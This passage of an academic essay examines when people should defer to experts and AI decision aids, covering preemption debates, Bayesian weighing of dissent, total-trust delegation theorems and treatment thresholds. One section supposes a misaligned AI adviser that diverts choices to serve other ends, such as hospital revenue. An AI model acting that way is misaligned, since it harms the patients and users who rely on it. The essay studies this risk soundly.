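Grundmann accepts that on his view laypeople must sometimes believe things that strike them as absurd. He doesn't think this counts heavily against the view, because some absurd-sounding claims are true. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, most people would expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be about 1.9 metres all the way round (12 divided by 2π).

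His solution works less well for the churchgoer. She has outside evidence only if she hears from people who disagree with her pastor, and she may not. Lackey thinks the total evidence view avoids the problem, since on that view beliefs are only as rational as the evidence for them. But someone raised in a closed community has mostly been given bad evidence, so weighing all of it may not help her, though the view does at least let new evidence count.

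In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises an objection to both Zagzebski's version of preemption and the modified ones. If a doctor abuses a patient and tells her that it is a normal examination, her own sense that something is wrong may not count, because whether an examination is normal is a medical question. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends preemption against Lackey by narrowing its scope. Under a narrow version, the patient can still rely on noticing that the doctor sends the nurse away or asks her to keep the visit secret, since neither observation takes medical knowledge. Grundmann also exempts what people know about themselves from the inside, so a doctor with a brain scan can't overrule a patient about whether she is in pain. But a careful abuser would avoid the obvious signs, and the patient would then have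 a good reason for alarm that she was not supposed to use. This seems a serious problem for the view.

### Keeping the reasons you already had

People often consult an expert and find that they already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem, and her teacher confirms that it is true. According to Zagzebski's preemption thesis, the student should now believe the theorem because her teacher does, rather than because of the proof. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption gives especially bad results when the two people already agree. He prefers a "Socratic approach", in which an authority also helps people see how their own considerations fit among the reasons for and against a view, and so understand the subject better.

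A preemptionist can reply that the student still has the proof and may use it to explain the theorem or solve the next problem, but can't count it as further support for the theorem. She probably keeps most of her understanding this way, because understanding why something is true is different from being more confident that it is. But it is odd to say that she follows the proof perfectly and yet shouldn't base her belief in the theorem on it.

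Katherine Dormandy, whom Lange cites alongside Jäger, objects that preemption cuts a belief off from good reasons that already supported it. Suppose you have read about alpine flowers and think the purple ones in a meadow are gentians. The botanist leading your hike agrees. If you now rely on her word alone and later learn that she invented her qualifications, you have no basis for the belief unless you remember to go back to your reading. If you had relied on both, your reading would still support the belief.

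The standard reply is that adding your reasons to the expert's view counts them twice. The botanist has probably read the same books. If she is 90 percent confident partly because of the shape of the leaves, and you then move to 95 percent for the same reason, you have become more confident without learning anything new. This is a good reason not to exceed her confidence, but it doesn't answer the point about fraud, because the shape of the leaves is evidence for gentians whether or not she is a real botanist. It seems best to match the expert's confidence and keep your own supporting reasons in case she turns out to be a fraud. Dormandy goes further and lets supporting reasons add to your confidence, but gives no weight to reasons against the expert's view because the expert has presumably considered and rejected them.

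### Belief has a third option

Keren accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski took an argument about action and applied it to belief, where it fails. Raz's investor must either sell the shares or keep them, and putting off the decision means keeping them, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment.

In the 100-question example, suppose you believe the adviser when you independently agree with her and suspend judgment when you don't. You will form 66 beliefs, of which 63 are true. Compared with following her every time, you have 3 false beliefs instead of 10, but you also give up 27 true ones. Whether that is better depends on how bad a false belief is relative to how good a true one is. If a true belief scores 1, a suspended judgment 0 and a false belief −*w*, following her every time scores 90 − 10*w* and suspending judgment on disagreements scores 63 − 3*w*. Suspending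 judgment scores higher when *w* is more than 27/7, or about 3.9. So if a false belief is at least four times as bad as a true one is good, you should suspend judgment when you disagree with her.

The objection is somewhat weaker if belief comes in degrees. Suspending judgment then means something like 50 percent confidence, but the adviser is still much more likely than that to be right when you disagree with her. You would do better to side with her, though less confidently, than to suspend judgment.

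Keren points out another difference between believing and obeying. A legislature can create a reason to drive on the left, but an expert can't create a good reason for belief. If a doctor says "cancer" on a hunch, the patient gets only a misleading reason, because the doctor had no good reason to pass on. So Keren argues that to believe someone on authority, we must be justified in thinking that they have good reasons. When nobody can follow how a machine works, its record may be our only evidence that its advice rests on good reasons.

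### Limited preemption and degrees of confidence

McMyler doubts that there can be preemptive reasons for belief, because Raz designed the concept for action. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann avoid the difficulty by treating an expert's view as an undercutting defeater, information that stops evidence from supporting a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. The colleague's remark about the red lamps is an example.

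Grundmann uses the case of Sara, a pupil, to explain how an expert's view can replace your own reasons. Sara learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not, though her everyday experience suggests that they are. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he was better at judging what it shows. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, her confidence will end up at least slightly different from his, and the difference will most likely be a mistake. She may have counted the same evidence twice, or given weight to something he knew was irrelevant. His view therefore gives her a reason to stop using her own experience on this question.

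The argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that his view rests on something outside physics, or that the same evidence permits several equally rational answers. If she has evidence he lacked, it still counts. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some weakened versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson could ever rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Constantin and Grundmann's version can, but mainly where the layperson has something to add.

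Bokros works with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If you were certain that an expert was the better judge of a claim, and you had no evidence that she lacked, you should adopt her credence. We are rarely certain of that, so Bokros proposes a weighted average:

new credence = *w* × (expert's credence) + (1 − *w*) × (your credence)

Here *w* is how confident you are that the expert is the better judge. If her credence is 0.9 and yours is 0.3, you should end up at 0.87 when *w* is 0.95, and at 0.72 when *w* is 0.7. Replacing your view completely corresponds to a *w* of exactly 1, which hardly anyone should reach. The total evidence view is therefore right in principle, though a layperson facing a recognised expert should give her own view so little weight that she does almost what preemptionists recommend. (This is deference about belief only. Total trust, being willing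 to let an adviser with the same values make any choice for you, asks for more.)

The model can also handle the case of a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. You may be 99 percent sure that your doctor is the better judge of medicines, but you are 99.9999 percent sure that you should not take that many, so you should lower your opinion of the doctor.

The weighted average gives the wrong answer if you know something that the expert doesn't. Bokros imagines an amateur detective who finds a clue that the police have missed. He should believe what the chief inspector would believe if she knew about the clue. He may be a poor judge of that, so it makes sense to tell her and ask again. With a decision aid, the equivalent is to enter the missing fact and run the aid again, but many systems have nowhere to enter such a fact.

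### What weighing changes

Averaging is also wrong when two people reached their views independently. If an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time and a person who is right 70 percent of the time both say yes, the probability of yes should rise to about 95 percent, because their agreement is better evidence than either opinion alone. An average would fall between 70 and 90 percent.

Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and each person is equally reliable whichever is correct. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely to say yes when yes is correct as when it is not, so the adviser's yes moves the odds to 9 to 1. A yes from a judge who is right 70 percent of the time multiplies those odds by 7/3, and a no multiplies them by 3/7. If you are that judge and you say no, the odds become 27 to 7, or a 79 percent chance that yes is correct. Each further independent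 no from someone as reliable as you multiplies the odds by 3/7 again.

| Dissenters, each right 70% of the time | Odds of yes to no | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| One | 27 : 7 | 79% |
| Two | 81 : 49 | 62% |
| Three | 243 : 343 | 41% |

A strict preemptionist would stay at 90 percent throughout. With one or two dissenters, weighing lowers your confidence, but the answer is still yes. If all you need is a verdict, you lose nothing by following the adviser. But weighing your own opinion tells you which of her verdicts are less secure, which makes your confidence slightly more accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of this accuracy, is the average squared gap between confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Always being 90 percent confident in the adviser's answer scores 0.090, while moving to 95 percent when you agree with her and 79 percent when you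 don't scores 0.084.

Three dissenters would change the verdict, and so would a single dissenter who was right more than 90 percent of the time on this kind of question, even if she was right only 70 percent of the time overall.

The starting odds matter too. Suppose only one in ten moles like this one is malignant. A "malignant" verdict from the 90 percent accurate adviser then raises the probability of cancer to just 50 percent, and one dissenter with 70 percent accuracy lowers it to 30 percent. But if the adviser has already allowed for how rare such cancers are, adjusting for that again would count it twice.

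This result depends on the three dissenters being independent, as it did with Goldman's guru and his followers. If two of them merely repeat the other, the probability of yes goes back to 79 percent. If there is more than about a 5 percent chance that they did so, the adviser's yes is again the likelier answer, and at a 50 percent chance its probability is about 74 percent. A small chance of copying matters this much because a single judge who is right 70 percent of the time errs 30 percent of the time, while three independent ones all err together less than 3 percent of the time.

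Suppose the adviser is right on 90 questions in 100 and you are right on 70. How often she is right when you disagree depends on how much your mistakes overlap. At one extreme, you are wrong whenever she is, so she is right every time you disagree. At the other, you are never both wrong, so you disagree on 40 questions and she is right on 30 of them, or 75 percent. If you know only these success rates, disagreeing with her isn't enough to make your answer more likely than hers.

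### Broken legs

An average of 70 percent doesn't show how much a person may know about one case. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this point in 1954 in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a certain night. Then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the formula, even if it generally predicts cinema visits much better than we do.

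The broken leg is a good exception because we can hardly be mistaken about it, it almost settles the question, and the formula did not include it. It counts as new evidence on every view discussed here except the strictest form of preemption. The burn that the clinician remembers on her patient's arm is fairly similar, since the photograph can't show when it happened, but a burn doesn't rule out cancer. Her feeling that the mole "just looks fine" is different because it comes from the same visible features that the system classified.

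Meehl favored the formulas. He later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more correct predictions than they rescue. Even a clinician with some real insight can easily do this. Suppose a system is right on 90 moles in 100, and a clinician overrules it on 10 of them, 3 of which it got wrong. She has found its errors at three times the rate expected by chance, but she has corrected 3 verdicts and spoiled 7, so accuracy falls from 90 percent to 86. How well people actually spot a machine's bad advice is a question for experiments, but this arithmetic suggests a strict standard for overruling a system. A clinician can meet that standard more easily with a known fact missing from the system's input than with an impression.

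### AI preemptionism and Lange's alternative

Lange rejects "AI preemptionism", his name for the view that when a system is a recognised authority in a domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a claim. He sees the view's appeal, since some narrow systems don't get tired, produce outputs that are easy to reproduce, and can improve faster than a person can. But he thinks the opacity of these systems makes the old objections to preemption more serious.

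One objection is that even a good authority may have overlooked something a layperson knows. Lange argues that when a system has an excellent record, people will tend to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account, and they will find its fallibility harder to detect than a human expert's. This problem seems more serious for a language model that has processed a whole patient record than for an image classifier. A clinician knows that the classifier's only input was a photograph, but she may have no idea which details in the record affected the language model's answer.

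Lange also thinks that opaque systems make it harder to escape misplaced trust. People can catch a human expert hesitating, contradicting herself or ignoring the standards of her field, but AI systems give fewer such signs and can also influence what information people see next. He may overstate the difference, because a hospital can check for inconsistencies by rewording cases, as noted earlier, though a single user with one output can't do much of this.

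The third objection is the one about giving up the basis of a belief, and I think opacity does make it worse.

A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a colleague's opinion can ask the colleague for reasons. If she replaces it with the output of an opaque system, she gets no reasons, so she has none to rely on if the system turns out to be faulty. A chatbot will give reasons on request, but they may not be what produced its answer.

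Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, on which the output adds to the user's reasons rather than replacing them. His more specific rule is that the user should withhold or reconsider deference in the four situations described earlier and otherwise defer.

This is very close to what Constantin and Grundmann recommend, although they call their view preemption.

| Situation | Lange's rule | Limited preemption |
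|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the tested domain | Withhold deference | The system is not an authority on it |
| The system shows bias or recurring errors | Withhold deference | Its authority is in doubt |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | Withhold or reconsider | Suspend judgment |
| The user has evidence that the system lacked | Weigh it, or run the system again | That evidence still counts |
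| None of these, but the user reads the same photograph differently | Defer | Defer |

In the last row, a total evidence view and a preemption view should give different results, but the clinician's own reading of the photograph makes no difference to her final belief under either. Lange says in a note that his defeaters include ordinary counterevidence as well as doubts about the source. If her reading counted as counterevidence, she would never have to defer to a system she disagreed with. But his four conditions mention only reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

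The practical difference between the two views depends on how we read "plausibly". When nobody can tell what a system took into account, it could plausibly have missed almost anything, so a generous reading would nearly always let users go back to weighing its advice against their own reasons. If the condition covers only facts that were not in the system's input, as with the broken leg, Lange's rule is the same as limited preemption. This strict reading seems better, because people easily find too many exceptions. On this reading, limited preemption also has the benefits Lange claims for his view, such as keeping experts engaged so that they don't lose their skills, because it requires them to watch for the same exceptions.

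If the clinician really added her own reasons to the system's output, her confidence would change. With the earlier figures for the mole, her dissent should lower the probability of melanoma from 90 percent to about 69. She would probably take a biopsy at either figure. At 90 percent she might be willing to cut out a wide margin of skin without waiting for the laboratory results, but not at 69.

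## When it is rational to let a better-informed adviser choose

Whether the clinician ends up 90 percent or 69 percent sure of melanoma, she still decides what to do about the mole. Her clinic could let the system decide whether to book a biopsy, without asking her. Philosophers and decision theorists have worked out when an idealised person should hand over a choice like this. Their theory compares the expected value of keeping the choice with that of handing it over. The expected value of each option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The theory leaves aside whether an adviser's view should replace the person's own reasons, as preemptionists hold.

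### Better evidence and better judgment

The distinction between an adviser who has more evidence and one who reasons better from the same evidence goes back to Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance*. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates it with a weather forecaster. He normally defers to her information, because she knows everything he knows about the weather and more, and to her judgment in forming opinions from it. If she is drunk, she still has the information, but he shouldn't trust the conclusions she draws from it. If she is sober but doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds, her judgment is sound but her information is incomplete.

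When you defer on both counts, Elga says that you treat the adviser as an expert. For any claim H, and any set of probabilities P′ that she might have,

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

In other words, if you learn that she gives rain 60 percent, you give it 60 percent. When you defer only to her judgment, you treat her as a "guru", and the rule becomes

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is whatever you know and she doesn't. If she gives rain 5 percent, but would give it 60 percent on hearing about the cloud-seeding, you should be at 60. This is the advice that Bokros gave the amateur detective.

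A lesion classifier could be at most a guru for the clinician, since she has evidence that it lacks. But the guru rule works only if the adviser can take that evidence into account, and a classifier trained only on photographs can't do this for a burn the patient had last month. The clinician has to do it herself. Suppose the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, and she thinks a recent burn on that spot is four times as likely if the mark is harmless as if it is melanoma. The odds fall to 3 to 8, a probability of about 27 percent. She has deferred to the classifier about the photograph but used her own judgment about the burn. This is a little too simple, because the burn may have changed how the skin looks, in which case the 60 percent already partly reflects it.

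Elga thinks it is rarely right to treat anyone as an expert or a guru. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust from people who can't be certain they picked a good one.

### Accuracy, agreement and handing over the choice

You could rate an adviser by whether you expect her probabilities to be more accurate than yours, by whether you would adopt them on hearing them, or by whether you would let her choose for you. In simple cases these tests give the same result. Suppose you think the chance of rain is 50 percent, and you think a forecaster is equally likely to announce 80 or 20 percent. You would adopt whichever she announces. Your expected Brier score is 0.25 and hers is 0.16 (lower is better), so you expect her to be more accurate. If you have to bet on rain or no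 rain, winning 1 point for a correct call and losing 1 for a wrong one, you expect 0 from your own guess and 0.6 from hers, so you would let her choose.

The tests agree because, if the adviser wants what you want and you would adopt her probabilities, she will choose whatever you would have chosen after hearing her probabilities. Letting her choose is like choosing with more information. In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) sets out David Blackwell's 1953 proof that acting on the more informative of two experiments never gives a worse expected result, whatever the decision.

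You can't match an adviser's probabilities exactly if it is uncertain about its own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Suppose you want to defer to the better of two diagnostic systems, and system A gives a 70 percent probability that A is the better one. If you learn that it is and then adopt all of A's probabilities, you will be only 70 percent sure of something you have just learned. Still, it seems clear that you can defer to a modest expert.

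One popular repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues think this is too weak. They imagine an adviser who always gives 80 percent to the wrong one of two possibilities. If this adviser learned that it was the expert, it would work out which possibility was true. So would you, so the repaired rule counts you as deferring. But if you let the adviser bet for you, it is certain to lose. They propose that you count as deferring to an adviser when you would give it "power of attorney", letting it use its own probabilities to make any decision on your behalf.

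### Total trust

What does someone have to think of an adviser to be willing to do that? Write π for your probabilities, Eπ for the estimates you base on them, and E for the adviser's estimates, whatever they turn out to be. You totally trust the adviser if

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. In words, if you learned that the adviser's estimate of some quantity was at least t, your own estimate would be at least t too. It follows that if you learned that its estimate was at most t, yours would be at most t. The quantity could be the millimetres of rain tomorrow or the benefit to a patient of having a mole removed. You don't have to match the adviser's number, so you can totally trust a modest expert.

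Dorst and colleagues prove that you would let an adviser who shares your values make every decision for you exactly when you totally trust it. An example shows why total trust is necessary; the proof that it is also sufficient takes longer. Suppose you don't totally trust a stockbroker: if you learned that she valued a certain share at $10 or more, you would still think it worth only $8. Her other possible valuations are all below $9. Now you have to take either the share or $9 in cash. If you let her choose, she will take the share whenever she values it at $10 or more, and each time you will expect to be a dollar worse off than if you had taken the cash yourself. Any gap in your trust produces some decision like this one, which you would do better to make yourself.

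Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a small example of the theorem. There are two states, *a* and *b*, which could stand for a malignant and a harmless mole. You think they are equally likely. If the state is *a*, the adviser will assign probability 0.8 to *a*. If it is *b*, the adviser will assign probability 0.9 to *b*. You can bet on either state, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong.

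| | Adviser's estimate of a bet on a | Adviser's estimate of a bet on b | Its choice | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Bet on a | 1 |
| State b | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Bet on b | 1 |

If you choose alone, you expect 0 from either bet. Delegating is worth 1, because the adviser favors the winning bet in both states. This adviser is unusual in that it is never wrong, even though it is never more than 90 percent sure. Delegating to one that chose correctly nine times in ten would be worth 0.8.

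Greater accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is not enough for total trust. Suppose a forecaster always announces either a 99 or a 1 percent chance of rain and is right nine times in ten. Her expected Brier score is about 0.098 against your 0.25, so she is far more accurate than you. Now suppose she can take a bet for you that wins $1 if it rains and loses $20 if it doesn't. When she announces 99 percent, she will take the bet, expecting to gain 79 cents. You know that her 99 percent means about 90, so you expect the bet to lose $1.10 and would rather turn it down yourself. A lesion classifier that was overconfident in the same way would be excellent on average and would still send home too many people whose moles it rated "99 percent harmless".

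Dorst and colleagues show that you totally trust an adviser's estimate of a quantity exactly when you expect it to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable way of scoring estimates. They also show that doing better on just one of these, the Brier score, guarantees very little.

Trusting an adviser on every yes-or-no question is not enough either. Two members of the team, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, found a counterexample by computer. You give three possible states probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. The adviser passes every test of trust about whether something is true, including tests of conditional probability. You are then offered a bet that wins 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. By the adviser's probabilities, the bet is worth taking whichever state you are in, but by yours it loses 0.26 on average. Tests of decision aids mostly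 count right and wrong answers, and this example suggests that an aid with a perfect result could still leave doubts about its choices when the stakes are lopsided.

The discussion so far concerns handing over every decision. But as Dorst and colleagues point out, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They define a local version of deference, in which you would let her make any decision whose outcome depends only on the weather. If you would let her do that, you totally trust her about the weather. The converse was still a conjecture when they wrote. The local version suits a classifier better, though few decisions about a mole depend only on whether it is malignant, since patients also differ in what they want.

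### An adviser who wants something else

Herrmann and colleagues then drop the assumption that the adviser shares your values. They distinguish universal delegation, in which the adviser makes every decision you might face, from context-specific delegation, which covers only some decisions or only those you are likely to face.

Universal delegation, which means letting an adviser make every possible choice for you, is provably rational only under a strict condition. Suppose you learned exactly what the adviser believes and wants. Whenever you would then prefer one act to another, the adviser must prefer it too, and whenever the adviser thinks one event more probable than another, you must then think it at least as probable. This requires nearly perfect alignment, because even a small difference in values can matter. For example, an adviser might share your beliefs and your wish to catch cancers,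 but care slightly more than you do about keeping scars small. For some pair of operations, that difference would lead it to pick the one you like less. Since universal delegation includes that choice, you would not hand over everything.

The condition is so demanding because it must hold for every decision. A single unfavourable decision rules out universal delegation, even if that decision is trivial and will probably never come up. The theorem therefore gives little reason to stop a classifier from making decisions about moles. It matters more for general-purpose agents that people use for whatever tasks arise.

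A limited range of decisions can make room for a good deal of disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues show this with a bet on rain, in a case where you and the adviser want the same things but differ in your beliefs. You are at 50 percent. The adviser will be at either 60 or 40 percent, and you think it is badly underconfident: if you learned that it was at 60, you would be certain of rain, and if you learned that it was at 40, you would be certain of a dry day. Someone will offer you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. The expected profits at three prices are:

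| Price of the ticket | You choose alone | The adviser chooses | You hear the adviser, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

You never lose by letting the adviser choose, whatever the ticket costs, and you gain if it costs between 40 and 60 cents. You would still disagree with some of its choices. At 90 cents, the adviser will refuse the ticket even when it estimates a 60 percent chance of rain, although knowing that estimate would make you certain of rain.

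The last column of the table, which is not part of their example, is a problem for anyone who argues that better knowledge confers authority. If you can hear the adviser's probabilities before you choose, you can do at least as well in expectation as by delegating, because you could always copy what it would have done. The theorems compare delegating only with choosing unadvised. To justify delegating rather than listening, you would also have to show, for example, that listening takes time you don't have or that you would use the advice badly. The second is a real possibility, given how easily clinicians find too many exceptions to a formula.

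### Likely problems and new problems

Most people who delegate don't know exactly which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues therefore weight each possible problem by how likely it is, and ask whether you would do better on average by delegating. An adviser whose aims differ somewhat from yours can pass this test if it knows sufficiently more than you do.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob can first find out one amount that is not in the box. But opening it gives him either 4 more than it gives Alice or 3 less, with equal chances, and he chooses to suit himself. If he wanted exactly what she wants, letting him choose would be worth about 2.33 to her. With his actual aims, it is worth about 1.92. His extra knowledge would have gained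 her a third of a point, and his aims cost her slightly more than that, so she should choose for herself. (The paper's score for Bob leaves out two of his correct choices, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't change the verdict.)

Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the acts available to it. A more capable agent solves the same problems better and also faces different ones. A program that reads photographs has to decide which patient to call in first only if it also runs the clinic's diary. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can reach only three boxes, while Bob can reach those and two better ones. If each is equally likely to come up, Alice makes about 0.67 a box by herself and 1.90 if Bob acts for her, so she should hire him even if he charges 1.20 a time.

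An agent's reach can outweigh very bad aims. If the worst it could do for you were better than the best you could do for yourself, it would be rational to delegate to it even if it were trying to harm you. Reach can also count against an agent with good aims and excellent judgment. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations as a situation that an AI system might get into and a person would not. If acting through the system brings you worse problems, its skill in handling them may not make up for that.

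### How much divergence to tolerate

Suppose an adviser is right 90 percent of the time when it serves your interests, and you are right 75 percent of the time. In some share *d* of cases, its choice serves another end and is worth nothing to you. A hospital's system might recommend whatever brings in the most revenue. If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, delegating is worth 0.9 × (1 − *d*) and choosing for yourself is worth 0.75. These are equal when *d* is one sixth. If *d* is higher, choosing for yourself is better, even though the adviser knows more than you do.

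The break-even share is 1 minus your accuracy divided by the adviser's. If you are right 80 percent of the time and the adviser 90 percent, it is 11 percent. On the very hard cases where Microsoft's system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent, it is about 57 percent. A large enough lead in accuracy can therefore make up for serious doubts about whose interests a system serves, at least when its worst choices are useless rather than harmful.

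That last condition matters a great deal. The table holds the accuracies at 90 and 75 percent and varies what happens in the diverted cases.

| In the diverted cases, the adviser's choice is | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Right for you half the time anyway | 37.5% |
| Worth nothing | 16.7% |
| Worth nothing, in cases that matter five times as much as the rest | 3.8% |
| As harmful as a right choice is good | 7.9% |

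You will probably have to guess what share of choices the adviser diverts, because an ordinary accuracy test only covers cases where nobody gains from a wrong answer. If you are handing over a single choice and can't take it back, only the average of your guesses matters, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you are 80 percent sure that the adviser never diverts a choice and 20 percent sure that it always does, the average is 20 percent, which is too high to justify letting it choose for you.

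If you can delegate one case at a time and see the results, a few bad outcomes would soon expose an adviser who always diverts. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as this kind of learning problem, and in their preliminary simulations a standard learning rule settled on the better arrangement. They add that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes blending an AI system's recommendation with one from a validated source, giving the AI a weight between 0 and 1 that is adjusted as evidence comes in. This did best overall in Dixon's mostly simulated tests, though a simpler rule that retreated towards the validated source did better when the AI was persistently poor. Blending makes sense for decisions that can be divided, such as how to invest a portfolio, but not for all-or-nothing ones, such as whether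 to remove a mole.

### What the theory takes for granted

These proofs assume a finite number of possible states. Weatherson shows that several results about deference, including the link between total trust and delegation, don't hold in general when there are infinitely many states. In one of his examples, a person who acts on better information is certain to lose, while a person with no information breaks even. The infinite case probably matters little for a classifier that reports whole percentages.

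The assumption that both parties maximise expected utility is more serious. It means that each has consistent probabilities and preferences and always picks the option with the best weighted average. Herrmann and colleagues admit that AI systems built on neural networks may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their choice with the context. There may then be no single answer to what the adviser believes and wants, so you can't work out what you would think if you learned it. They reply that if universal delegation is hard to justify with a consistent and transparent agent, it will be harder with an opaque one, so their result is a lower bound on the difficulty. That seems right for universal delegation. For a narrow task, a system with no stable preferences could still have a good record, which would be a better guide than any account of its aims.

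The theory assumes that your beliefs about the adviser are coherent. You need a probability for each opinion it might have, and a settled view of what you would conclude from each. Real people don't have these, and an adviser may give an opinion on something they had never thought about. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) argues that the usual way of modelling deference has problems when the person deferring is not an ideal reasoner, even if the expert is.

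Coherent beliefs can also be badly mistaken. Total trust depends only on what you expect, so you can have it in a quack. Lackey's churchgoer might well let her pastor make every decision for her, and that would be consistent with the theorem. The break-even sum has the same limitation. If you are right 75 percent of the time and believe a system is right 90 percent of the time, you will expect delegating to raise your accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the system is really right 70 percent of the time, delegating will lower it by 5.

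## Why a good prediction does not settle a decision

Suppose a clinician's system gives a patient a 30 percent chance of having some disease, and she rightly trusts that figure because the system's percentages have matched the outcomes in past cases. She still doesn't know whether to treat him, because that also depends on how much the treatment would help him if he is ill and how much it would hurt him if he isn't. A system trained only to recognise the disease hasn't learned how large that benefit or harm would be.

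### The treatment threshold

Medicine has had a formula for this since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published their threshold model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out how it works. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, both measured on the same scale. Treating does an average of *p*B of good and (1 − *p*)H of harm. It is worth doing when *p*B is greater than (1 − *p*)H, which rearranges to

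*p* > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit to a sick person is four times the harm to a healthy one, H:B is 1:4 and the threshold is 20 percent, so the patient with a 30 percent probability should have the treatment. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 percent and he should not. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how much thresholds can differ in practice. Doctors may treat for malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

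H and B depend partly on medical facts and partly on what the patient minds. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original model left out the patient's preferences, and they add a term for how much the patient dislikes the treatment's harms relative to the disease's.

Suppose a drug halves a 20 percent risk of a serious complication in people who have a disease, and causes numb fingers in 2 percent of everyone who takes it. One patient thinks the complication and the numbness are equally bad. If he is ill, the drug removes 10 points of risk and adds 2, a net benefit of 8. If he is healthy, it only adds the 2. His ratio of harm to benefit is 1:4, so he should take the drug if his chance of being ill is above 20 percent. Another patient is a pianist who minds numb fingers twice as much. For her, the harm counts as 4 and the net benefit as 6, so her threshold is 40 percent. If each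 has a 30 percent chance of being ill, he should take the drug and she should refuse it, even though the prediction and the trial data are the same for both.

Many systems predict an event, such as another blood clot, rather than a diagnosis. The risk above which treatment is worthwhile is the chance that the drug causes harm, multiplied by how bad the patient thinks that harm is compared with a clot, divided by the share of clots that the drug prevents. If a blood thinner prevents four clots in five and causes serious bleeding in 4 percent of patients, someone who thinks a bleed and a clot equally bad should take it when the risk of another clot is above 5 percent. Someone who thinks a bleed three times as bad should take it only when that risk is above 15 percent. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that many guidelines and most authors call a five-year risk above 30 percent high and a risk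 of 3 percent or less low, and that it isn't clear how anyone calculated those figures.

Under the formula, a better prediction also matters only when it changes the treatment decision. If the clinician estimates a 45 percent chance of disease and the system estimates 30 percent, they disagree about treatment only for patients whose thresholds lie between those figures. For other patients, she could be quite wrong about the probability and still make the right decision.

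### Predicting something close to what matters

A system may be very good at predicting something that is only a proxy for what the decision is about. The best-known case is from Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospitals used this prediction as a measure of need.

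The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent around $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

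The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on its own national data. When they worked together to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, fell by 84 percent. New York's regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, asking it to either show that the product didn't discriminate or stop using it. None of this required a more accurate model in the usual sense, and the original algorithm would still have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted cost.

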